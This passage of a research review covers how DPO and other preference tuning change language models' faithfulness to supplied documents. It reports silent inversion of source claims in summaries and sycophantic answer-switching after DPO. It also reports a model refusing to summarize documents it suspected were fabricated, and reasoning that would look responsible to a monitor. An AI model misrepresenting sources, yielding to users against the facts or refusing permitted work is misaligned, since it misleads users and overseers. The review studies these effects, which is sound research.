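In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of newer models, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They gave each model a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", worded in 19 ways, and asked in separate questions whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. A model counted as following the context only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. The team kept only facts that a model got right without the false statement,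 and dropped two of the 18 models for knowing too few of the facts.

Instruction-tuned models generally followed the context less than their base versions, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B accepted the false belief 18.1% more on average than its base version. For the smallest Llama model, the result depended on the wording of the statements. The base version followed them more when they varied in certainty, and the instruction-tuned version followed them more when they varied in the source they named.

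These results fit a decline in context use, but they are weak evidence about grounded answers. The context is one short claim, not a document, and the question is about the world, so a model that rejects London is right. The instruction-tuned versions also went through whatever mix of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning their developers used, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the difference.

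### DPO and the choice of passages

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, examined which kinds of passage a model uses at different stages of training. They tested two Llama and two OLMo 2 models after SFT, after DPO, and in most cases after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For each feature of a passage, such as its length, they computed an AUROC score, which is the chance that a passage the model used has a higher value on that feature than one it failed to use. A score of 0.5 means that the feature makes no difference.

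SFT made all four models more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. A clumsy passage may therefore have less influence than a fluent one, even if it contains the answer.

DPO moved these sensitivities back towards their level before SFT in Llama-3.2-1B, but made Llama-3.1-8B more sensitive to wording that resembled the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the preference data. In the larger model's pairs, the chosen side resembled the question more than the rejected side by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.008 for the smaller model. Across features, whether the AUROC ended above or below 0.5 broadly followed the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected. The pattern held on two question-answering datasets and was weaker on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset with more realistic evidence.

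This evidence is only suggestive. The two Llama models differ in size as well as training data, and the team did not test whether changing the preference pairs changed the sensitivities. Both answers in a pair also share the same prompt, so the measured differences appear to lie in the answers. The explanation therefore also has to assume that a model that learns to write answers with some feature comes to rely on passages with that feature. Outliers may also distort some of the figures. The rejected texts for the larger model averaged −166 on a readability scale that normally runs from about 0 to 100.

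Overall use of the context changed much less. On the two datasets with counterfactual passages, Llama-3.2-1B gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout SFT and DPO. One of those datasets came from Goyal and colleagues, so the steep decline they found is not inevitable, at least for this model and training mixture.

DPO can change a model's overall reliance on the source much more when the preference pairs directly concern that reliance. Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO amplified unfaithfulness on safety topics more than any other single stage. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), by contrast, DPO on knowledge-conflict pairs produced the largest grounding gains of the methods compared.

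### Style, compliance and support in one system

The most direct test of the trade-off would measure naturalness, rule compliance and source support in one document-based system, before and after preference tuning. No published study appears to do all of this. A few come close, but their results do not support a single trade-off.

In *AD4EDU* (2026), models work from a university lecture to write audio descriptions, which tell listeners what is on screen. The study compares nine SFT models with versions that also went through DPO. After DPO, compliance with an accessibility standard fell in all nine by a mechanical check and in seven by a broader one. Similarity between text and image, measured by CLIPScore, rose in all nine, and an automatic quality rating rose in seven. In head-to-head comparisons, the DPO versions did not clearly beat the SFT versions. Preference training therefore reduced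 compliance here and, if anything, slightly improved how well the descriptions matched the picture. However, CLIPScore is only a rough guide to whether the source supports a description, and it would probably miss a number miscopied from a slide.

The most detailed measurements come from Han (2026), *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han first trained the model with SFT on 519 answers rewritten as short, plain prose. The share of responses with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then looked at two behaviours that the training had not targeted.

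Han tested whether the models answered without evidence, using KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark on social bias. Its ambiguous items describe people in a short passage and ask a question the passage does not settle, so the correct choice is "unknown". The original model named someone on 18.6% of 8,139 such items. This rate was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher for three models trained on the short style, and 1.4 to 1.6 points lower for three models trained on the original long answers to the same prompts.

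The average gap of 2.3 points between the two groups is fairly certain, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6, but two of the three short-style models were not clearly worse than the original. Han also trained models on answers cut to the same length, and on short answers that kept their hedges, but could not tell which feature of the style mattered.

The other behaviour was including the risk warnings that Korean industry rules require in investment advice. A strict text-matching program found the required warnings in 27.6% of cases before style training and 6.1% afterwards. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap between them shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 and 800 characters and was indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Most of the lost compliance can therefore be reproduced by asking for shorter answers. Assigning the length is a stronger control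 than the one in *Dancing in Chains*, which selected answers that happened to be short.

A further round of SFT, on answers that contained the warnings, raised the rate to 94.5% while responses to ordinary prompts stayed short. Han also applied DPO with 2,757 preference pairs on social bias, once to the style-trained model and once to the model that had learned the warnings:

| Measure | Style model → with DPO | Style and warnings → with DPO |
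|---|---|---|
| Chooses "unknown" when the passage does not settle the question | 80.1% → 92.8% | 87.8% → 97.0% |
| Answers correctly when the passage does settle it | 89.8% → 88.6% | 86.2% → 86.8% |
| Includes the required warnings | Not measured after DPO | 94.5% → 89.3% |
| Responses containing non-Korean text | 4.9% → 20.7% | Not reported after DPO |

DPO made both models much better at withholding answers the passage did not support, with little effect on questions they could answer. However, the style model then wrote less natural Korean, with stray fragments of Chinese, and the other model omitted more warnings. Faithfulness to the passage improved while some fluency and rule compliance declined, the reverse of the trade-off one might expect from preference training.

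The passages in KoBBQ are short and its answers are multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to long reports. Han ran each order of the later stages only once, and the records do not show which version of the model produced each set of answers about investments.

Other experiments improved several measures at once. In *Empathy by Design* (2025), DPO on healthcare conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's empathy score from 0.71 to 0.83 and its entailment score from 0.801 to 0.844. This is evidence that a pleasant manner does not have to conflict with factual consistency, though consistency in a conversation is not the same as support from a supplied document.

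*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) found the opposite in simulated counselling, where a counsellor should be attuned to the client while still pursuing the goal. Preference training weakened persistence with the goal on all three base models tested but improved attunement on only two, so the loss can occur without the expected gain. These conversations had no source documents either.

### Longer answers against an instruction

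Preference optimization can also weaken rule compliance when the preference pairs reward something else. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese in *CantoneseLLM v2*. SFT had damaged the models' reasoning, and the smaller one often skipped it, so they used DPO to restore it.

They had each model write four answers to every prompt, two under ordinary instructions and two under instructions to be extremely detailed. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the answers. The team's formula combined these scores with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, but it did not reward following the user's instructions. They also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. Gemini did not favour the detailed answers. For the smaller model, these averaged 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary ones.

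DPO restored the reasoning, and the smaller model's average benchmark score rose from 49.0 to 59.2. But the models were instructed to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and the share of replies that did so fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On a set of 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.3 to 77.4, and 29 of its replies did not begin with an option letter. The scoring program read the option from the start of the reply, so it could mark a correct answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to their selection of preference pairs, which trained the models to favor longer answers even when instructed to give a single letter.

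## Tulu 3 and OLMo 3: safety rules that override the source

Zahraei and colleagues gave language models documents with false or offensive conclusions and asked for one-sentence summaries. Some summaries stated the opposite conclusion, with no sign that the model had changed it. In two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, unfaithful summaries became more common after DPO, especially on subjects that safety training covers. The team suspects that the preference pairs trained the models to prioritize safety over the source, but their follow-up experiments only partly support this.

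The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops both model families. It releases OLMo 3's preference pairs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Tulu 3's checkpoints are also public, so Zahraei and colleagues could compare the same model before and after DPO.

### Documents that differ in one claim

The FaithConflict dataset contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and reads like a report on a large study by several institutions. They differ only in the central claim, which appears in three places. The confirming version makes a claim that models accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, while the opposing version makes one they reject, such as that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. Any difference in how faithfully a model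 summarizes the two versions should therefore come from the claim.

Safety topics account for 386 of the pairs and include health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social bias. Another 248 concern plain facts and mathematics, where repeating a false claim does little harm. The remaining 306 concern contested political, historical and scientific questions, on which the team expected models to have no firm belief.

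The main measure is a difference between two rates:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful rate on confirming sources} - \text{faithful rate on opposing sources}$$

After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 summarized 96.2% of the confirming sources faithfully and 70.1% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 26.1 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, 276 had a faithful summary only for the confirming source and 31 only for the opposing one, and the difference of 245 pairs is 26.1% of the total. FaithGap measures how much disagreement with the source affects a model's faithfulness, not how faithful it is overall, so a model that garbled both versions equally often would have a FaithGap of zero.

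An LLM judge sorted the summaries into eight categories. The examples below are invented summaries of the document on infant sleep:

| Category | Example | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Report with an open disclaimer | The same sentence, then a separate note that this contradicts medical advice. | Yes |
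| Hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Appended correction | A study backed stomach sleeping. However, infants are safer on their backs. | No |
| Reframing | This satirical text imagines a study of infant sleep. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
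| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

The judge's verdict of faithful or unfaithful matched the majority of five human annotators on each of 100 summaries. However, the rubric is strict about hedging and counts "according to the document" as a distancing phrase, even though Rashkin and colleagues' test for support uses almost the same wording.

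### What changed between SFT and DPO

Zahraei and colleagues also tried several other tasks on the same documents. In one, the model reasoned in writing before it summarized. In others it answered a question about the study's conclusion, decided whether the document supported a claim, or copied out the conclusion almost word for word. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points, before and after DPO:

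| Task | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 70B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
| Summary after written reasoning | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Answering a question | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Judging whether the document supports a claim | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
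| Copying out the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap grew in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but how much it grew depended heavily on the task. For Tulu 3 8B, the gap quadrupled on plain summaries but not when the model answered a question, because the gap there was already 26.3 points before DPO. When the model reasoned first, it reported opposing sources more faithfully after DPO (73.9%, up from 67.3%), but the gap still grew because its summaries of confirming sources improved even more.

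Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did not undo the change in either family. On plain summaries, the final gaps were 23.2 and 31.4 points for the two Tulu 3 models and 11.6 and 21.0 points for the two OLMo 3 models.

The damage was clearest on safety topics, where the share of faithful reports in Tulu 3 70B's summaries of opposing sources fell from 90.9% before DPO to 36.3% after it. DPO mostly replaced these reports with silent inversions, which rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, or about 180 of the 386 documents. The SFT model rarely hedged on these documents, and hedging rose slightly after DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made an override visible.

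In the published figures for each topic, weighted by the number of documents, safety topics account for about 17 of the 20 points by which Tulu 3 8B's gap grew on plain summaries, and about 23 of the 27 points for the 70B model. The gap on contested questions stayed near zero. Both results fit the idea that a safety rule overrides the source. But the 8B model's gap on facts and mathematics also grew, from 6.1 to 21.0 points, and a safety rule would not obviously explain that growth, because none forbids a model to report that a study made a mathematical error.

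### Testing the explanation

According to *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 built its preference pairs by collecting four answers to each prompt from different models and having GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. None of the ratings was for harmlessness, so this account does not quite match Zahraei and colleagues' explanation that the pairs marked faithful summaries of objectionable sources as rejected for being harmful.

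A faithful summary could still lose under this system if the judge checked it against real-world facts instead of the document. In an invented example, the faithful summary earns 4 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction following, 3 for honesty and 1 for truthfulness, an average of 3.25. A summary that silently corrects the source earns 3, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.5, and becomes the chosen answer. Zahraei and colleagues do not report how often such pairs occur. If they are common, the rule that overrides the source is closer to "be truthful" than to "be harmless", which would also explain why the gap grew on mathematics.

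The explanation has a bigger problem for OLMo 3, because no judge compared the answers in about half of the pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes building these pairs with a method called delta learning, which takes the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer, so no judge penalized a faithful summary in these pairs for passing on a harmful claim.

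#### Removing the safety data

To test the role of safety training directly, Zahraei and colleagues trained models from Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu 3's data and methods. For one version, they kept only the SFT and DPO answers that an LLM classifier confidently judged free of refusals, warnings, moral reasoning and safety-minded softening, and repeated some of these to restore the original amount of data. Filtering lowered the average safety test score after DPO from 80.1 to 48.4, so it evidently removed much of the data that teaches safe behaviour.

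| FaithGap after DPO | All data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All documents | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data barely changed the overall gap because a decline on facts and mathematics partly offset a 7.5-point improvement on safety topics. Even on safety topics, about four fifths of the gap remained. DPO widened that gap by 23.3 points with the full data and by 18.0 points without the safety data. Safety examples therefore seem to contribute to the problem without being its main source, at least in this pair of training runs.

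The answers the filter kept may matter as much as those it removed. The classifier was instructed to treat answers that merely correct a fact as unrelated to safety, so such answers could remain in the training data. They may have taught the model to correct its sources as well as its users.

#### Scoring answers with the reward model

The team also scored answers with Tulu 3's reward model. This is an indirect test of what the preference data favour, because DPO does not use a reward model. For each document, they wrote a faithful and an unfaithful answer from fixed templates, in two formats, and kept length, tone and fluency the same. The reward model did not generally reward overriding the source, but it favoured the faithful answer in fewer pairs on safety topics (78.6%) than on contested questions (97.4%).

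If that weakness explained the models' behaviour, they should override the source most on the topics where the reward model favours faithful answers least. The next table combines some of the published categories and compares the reward model's preferences with the summaries of opposing sources that the finished Tulu 3 8B wrote:

| Topic | Reward model prefers the faithful answer | Tulu 3 8B summarizes faithfully |
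|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 23% | 67% |
| Health and science misinformation | 59% | 57% |
| Social bias | 86% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 86% |
| Contested questions | 97% | 93% |

The reward model's preferences match the language model's behaviour poorly. On social bias, the reward model strongly favours faithful answers, yet the language model reported only half of those documents as written. The language model was faithful two thirds of the time on plain facts, even though the reward model usually favours the unfaithful answer there.

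The preference for faithful answers on safety topics disappeared when summaries written by models replaced the templates. The average difference in score was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Zahraei and colleagues think this is because the real unfaithful answers were fluent, well-organized corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality. If so, the reward model does trade faithfulness to the source for polish, and the templates could not reveal this because their faithful and unfaithful answers were equally polished. At each of eight points in OLMo 3 7B's DPO run, unfaithful summaries also scored higher than faithful ones on safety topics.

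#### Rebuilding the pairs

Retraining Tulu 3 8B with faithful summaries of opposing sources as the chosen answers cut its gap from 21.6 points to 10.7, which is the most direct evidence for the explanation. On safety topics, the retrained model summarized 85.0% of opposing sources faithfully, compared with 55.2% for Ai2's released model.

Before DPO, the model's gap on this test was only 6.3 points, and it summarized 88.4% of all opposing sources faithfully, compared with 86.7% after DPO on the rebuilt pairs. The result shows that a DPO stage need not cause the damage that Ai2's standard one did, but skipping DPO would have worked slightly better on this test. The new run used only 1,119 pairs, whereas Ai2 had used about 271,000, so a fairer test would add the rebuilt pairs to the standard ones. Zahraei and colleagues also did not check whether the retrained model was still safe or as capable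 as before.

### How much of the blame belongs to DPO

In the team's own training run with the full data, SFT alone produced a gap of 9.7 points, about 44% of the final 21.8. Zahraei and colleagues therefore describe DPO as the stage that amplifies the problem most, not as its only cause. They note that another algorithm trained on the same preferences might have the same effect, but they did not test one.

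A study of a different fault in the same models suggests that it might. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Almost nothing in the preference data resembles this behaviour, since only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers do what the user asked.

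The cause seems to be a difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the delta-learning pairs, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it fell to 0.6%. Six other preference methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase. The increase apparently depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which all of these preference methods use.

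A habit of overriding sources could spread in the same way. Larger models in FaithConflict usually had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family, so OLMo 3's chosen answers may have come from a model that overrides its sources more often. Nobody has tested this, and overriding sources and giving in to users do not always increase together. After DPO, Tulu 3 8B gave in to users slightly less often, while its gap on plain summaries quadrupled.

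If the habit is spread across many pairs that each look harmless, developers will struggle to find it by reading the pairs. Ai2 quotes researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, who write that the instructions implied by a preference dataset "cannot be naively inspected, understood, and debugged".

### Prompts and real health posts

An easier remedy would be to ask for faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document stated and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. Ten became more faithful to opposing sources, and GPT-4o gained the most, at 17.5 points. One did not change and four got worse, including Tulu 3 8B, which lost 5.2 points.

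Gemma 3 12B lost the most, 6.6 points, because the instruction ruled out disclaimers as well as corrections. Without the instruction, its summaries had often reported an objectionable claim and then added an explicit disclaimer. With the instruction, its share of faithful summaries on social bias fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A better prompt would presumably ask for a faithful report and allow a separate note.

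Asking for written reasoning often made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. After reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 10.3% of opposing sources and 42.4% of confirming ones, because it often classified the document as fabricated or a parody. The documents were fabricated, so the suspicion was reasonable, but the task was to summarize them. The reasoning would also look responsible to a monitor who didn't know the task.

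Changing the model's internal activations had a stronger effect in a small test. In Gemma 3 27B, the team found a pattern of activity that separates opposing from confirming documents. When they removed it, 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, and 1 of 18 faithful ones became unfaithful. They selected these 30 documents by hand, and a different scoring method gave a lower success rate.

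Models changed real posts less severely than they changed the templates. The team gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts, averaging 38 words, that contained health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly because they hedged. Silent inversion occurred in only 2 of 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models soften the claims instead of reversing them because the posts assert them less forcefully than the templates do. Reasoning first also lowered the average unfaithful rate here, from 40.9% to 30.5%.

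The team treat the rates for the posts as a lower bound on how often models override sources they disagree with. This is doubtful because they had no matching posts with true claims. A model might write "the user claims" about any anonymous post, true or false, which would count as hedging under the strict rubric. The posts are stronger evidence that inversion depends on how a document presents its claim than that models override two in five posts because they disagree with them.

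### Whether to report a false claim as written

Changing or suppressing what a source says can be harder to notice than adding an unsupported fact. A summary that reverses false medical advice contains correct medical advice, so a reader who checks it against general knowledge will find nothing wrong. Comparing the summary with the source would expose the reversal, but Zahraei and colleagues note that the usual faithfulness benchmarks contain only harmless sources. A model can therefore score well on them and still misreport harmful ones.

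The case for reporting a claim as written is strongest when someone needs to know what the source contains. A doctor needs a patient's account of their symptoms even where it conflicts with medical knowledge, and a fact-checker cannot rebut a leaflet's main claim if the summary omits it. Silent correction can also mislead the person it is meant to protect. A parent who reads a corrected summary of the infant sleep document may conclude that the document is sound and trust its other advice. The model may also be wrong, since a discovery made after its training can look just like a false claim.

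One argument against always reporting a source faithfully is that people often read a summary without its source. The phrase "a large study confirmed" makes a fabricated finding sound authoritative, and anyone can copy that sentence without the document or the disclaimer. The reader's purpose is also often unclear. Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests to report a source, but a parent who asks for a summary of advice on infant sleep probably intends to act on it. A developer could also reasonably want a model to refuse to write a clean, quotable version of a racist claim.

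An open disclaimer addresses most of these concerns, because the reader learns both what the source claims and why to distrust it. Silently reversing the source's claim is much harder to defend, since a warning would protect the parent equally well without misrepresenting the document. The main disagreement is over hedges and refusals, which depart from the source but do not reverse it. A hedge such as "the study claims" is accurate even when the study's claim is false, and with a refusal the reader at least knows that something is missing.

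FaithGap counts all of these departures equally, so two models with similar gaps can pose very different risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Tulu 3 70B after DPO had gaps of 32.3 and 31.2 points on plain summaries. On opposing safety documents, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim 1.3% of the time, while Tulu 3 inverted it 46.9% of the time. A developer who accepts refusals on such material would see a much smaller problem in Claude, but neither model would be much use to someone cataloguing health misinformation.

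## Context-DPO: preference pairs that favour the document

Preference pairs can train a model to follow its source as well as to override it. Zahraei and colleagues showed this on a small scale with their rebuilt pairs for safety content. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already turned the idea into a general method in *Context-DPO*. They give a model a false passage, then mark the answer that follows the passage as chosen and the true answer as rejected. The method works very well on questions like those in the training pairs and less well on others. It also trains a model to repeat false claims from documents, which is right for a summary but often wrong when someone wants to know the facts.

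### Building a pair

The pairs come from ConFiQA, a dataset of 18,000 questions about well-known people, places and works. Bi and colleagues chose popular subjects so that models would already have learned the facts well. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4 write a description of about 100 words around each one. They then replaced the key fact throughout each description with something of the same type, such as another country.

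One question asks for the currency of the country that *Gully Boy*, a 2019 Hindi-language film about a rapper in Mumbai, comes from. The original context describes the film as Indian and gives India's currency as the rupee. The altered context describes it as American and goes on to describe the United States and the dollar. In shortened form, the two answers are:

- **Chosen:** The film comes from the United States, whose currency is the dollar.
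- **Rejected:** The film comes from India, whose currency is the rupee.

Both answers use the same template, so they differ only in their facts. The label depends only on the passage, so a judge's preference for warmth or length can't affect it. Wangsajaya and colleagues recommend preference pairs whose two answers match on features such as fluency and length, and Context-DPO's pairs come close to this.

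Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose that, given the altered context, the model produces the chosen answer with probability 0.2 and the rejected one with probability 0.6. After some training, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the scores are

$$s_{\text{chosen}} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.55, \qquad s_{\text{rejected}} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx -0.90.$$

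The difference rises from 0 to 1.45, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.21. Both answers open with "The film comes from", so those words cancel out of the difference. The training signal starts at the name of the country, where the answer can follow either the passage or the model's memory.

### Results on the models of 2024

The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to questions about a single altered fact.

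| Model | Before training | Reworded request | SFT on the chosen answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Context-DPO did best on every model, but it reached only 47% to 55% on the hardest questions, which require a chain of two to four altered facts. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

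The reworded request attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion. This alone more than doubled Qwen2's rate. Some of the original failures therefore probably came from how the question was interpreted, because the plain question is about the world rather than the text.

SFT barely helped, although it trained on the same chosen answers. The SFT settings may have been weak, since SFT on conflicting passages did better in a later audit.

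Context-DPO also worked on altered passages from another dataset, Natural Questions. The average rate rose from 55% to 94%, on a looser measure that also allows the true answer to appear.

Bi and colleagues checked for damage to factual knowledge using TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, without any passage. Accuracy on its first multiple-choice measure changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the models seem to have kept what they knew. But the test doesn't measure how they use that knowledge when a passage contradicts it.

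### Pairs from the model's own answers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make preference pairs without writing false passages. In their method, *SSFO* (self-supervised faithfulness optimization), the model answers each question twice, once with a retrieved passage and once from memory. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer written with the passage over the one written from memory when the passage is present. The method needs fewer than a thousand pairs and no labels from people or a stronger model.

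The rejected answer can be correct. If a model answers from memory that Kyiv is in Europe, and that matches the passage, the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in wording. SSFO may therefore teach a model to write more like its passages as well as to rely on them.

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answers in real passages, and MemoTrap, which asks for a familiar saying with a different last word. A response counts as correct if the required answer appears anywhere in it.

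| Test and model | Before training | Context-DPO | SSFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 73.5% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| NQ-Swap, Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| NQ-Swap, Mistral 7B | 67.8% | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap, Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| MemoTrap, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.2% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| MemoTrap, Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 33.2% | 37.2% |

SSFO did better in five of the six comparisons. Context-DPO helped on altered passages but hardly changed the results on sayings, so its gains did not carry over to every kind of conflict. But the scoring favours copying. In one published example, the SSFO model answers a question about cultural imperialism by repeating the passage's definition almost word for word.

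Both answers in a pair lost probability during SSFO training, as often happens with DPO, but here the lost probability seems to have gone to more faithful answers. On MemoTrap, the requested last word became more likely as the memorized one became less likely, and the probabilities of other words hardly changed. Tang and colleagues strengthened the effect by giving the rejected answer more weight in the loss, which raised five of the six SSFO scores in the table.

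Pairs with more varied errors may also work better. In a test of 200 knowledge conflicts in *SFAD* (2026), DPO did better on every measure with pairs that include swapped names and inverted relations than with ConFiQA pairs.

### Nine recipes from one starting model

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, a September 2026 audit by Prakhar Gupta and Vaibhav Gupta, compares nine ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. Five use GRPO, three use SFT and one uses DPO on 4,500 ConFiQA pairs.

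In the main test, CounterFact, the model first completes statements from memory, and the audit keeps the 1,089 facts the model gets right. The model then sees a false version of each fact and completes the statement again. The score is the share of answers that follow the false version, counting only answers that follow either that version or the model's memory.

On ConFiQA, the dataset used for training, DPO raised this rate from 0.586 to 0.964. For the 3B model it rose from 0.362 to 0.961, and three other models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families ended between 0.942 and 0.980. The 1.5B model gained much less on CounterFact:

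| Training method | Training data | Change on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers | Ordinary questions | +0.011 |
| GRPO, with an added citation reward | Ordinary questions | +0.004 |
| GRPO, rewarding the passage's answer | False passages | +0.008 |
| SFT | Examples without conflicts | +0.025 |
| SFT | 78% conflicts | +0.062 |
| DPO | ConFiQA pairs | +0.087 |

The DPO gain averaged 0.092 over four runs, so it is reliable, but it is only about a quarter as large as the gain on ConFiQA. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, the rate rose only from 0.684 to 0.716.

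The size of this contrast depends partly on how the audit counts answers, because the rate leaves out responses that name neither answer or both. On a set of 137 ConFiQA questions where every response counted, the share that gave only the passage's answer rose from 46.7% to 75.9%, a large gain but well short of 96%. When an LLM judge relabelled a sample of responses, the share it labelled as following the passage rose from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA and from 45% to 61% on CounterFact. The sample was small, but one author labelled 100 responses by hand and agreed with the judge more often than with the automatic measure. The gain may therefore carry over to other tests better than the headline figures suggest.

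The recipes also use different data and different amounts of training, so the table cannot show how GRPO, SFT and DPO rank as methods. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge this.

### Why GRPO changed so little

In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same request, a reward function gives each one a score $r_i$, and each answer then gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

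Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lambert explains that this avoids the separate value model PPO uses to estimate how good an answer should be. The rest of the objective, given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), limits the size of each update and penalizes distance from the reference model.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two good answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that request.

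In the audit, 61.3% of the groups in the training data had no variation in reward. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this with a short round of SFT that made the passage's answer appear more often, but the share stayed at about 62%, and the same GRPO recipe then added only 0.001 to the CounterFact rate.

The rewards were also a poor match for the test. Four of the five GRPO recipes trained on ordinary questions from HotpotQA, which asks for answers that combine facts from several passages. A model can improve its answers and citations on these questions without choosing between a passage and a conflicting memory. Rewarding correct answers did raise the HotpotQA score, a measure of word overlap, from 0.442 to 0.563. The fifth recipe rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer when the passage was false. It still gained only 0.008 on the test, but the audit ran it just once, for 200 steps.

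GRPO can change how a model uses its context when the training examples target that behaviour. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on questions whose passages either did or did not contain the answer. Adding answerable examples improved the models' answers, but they invented more when the passage was insufficient. With more unanswerable examples, they invented less but declined questions they could have answered. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, a model could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

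### Strengthening what was already there

Gupta and Gupta also disabled attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, one at a time to find which mattered most when the passage and memory disagreed. In the 1.5B model, at least seven of the eight most important heads, out of 336, were the same before and after training in every recipe they checked this way, including DPO. The eight most important heads in a test of recall from memory were all different from these.

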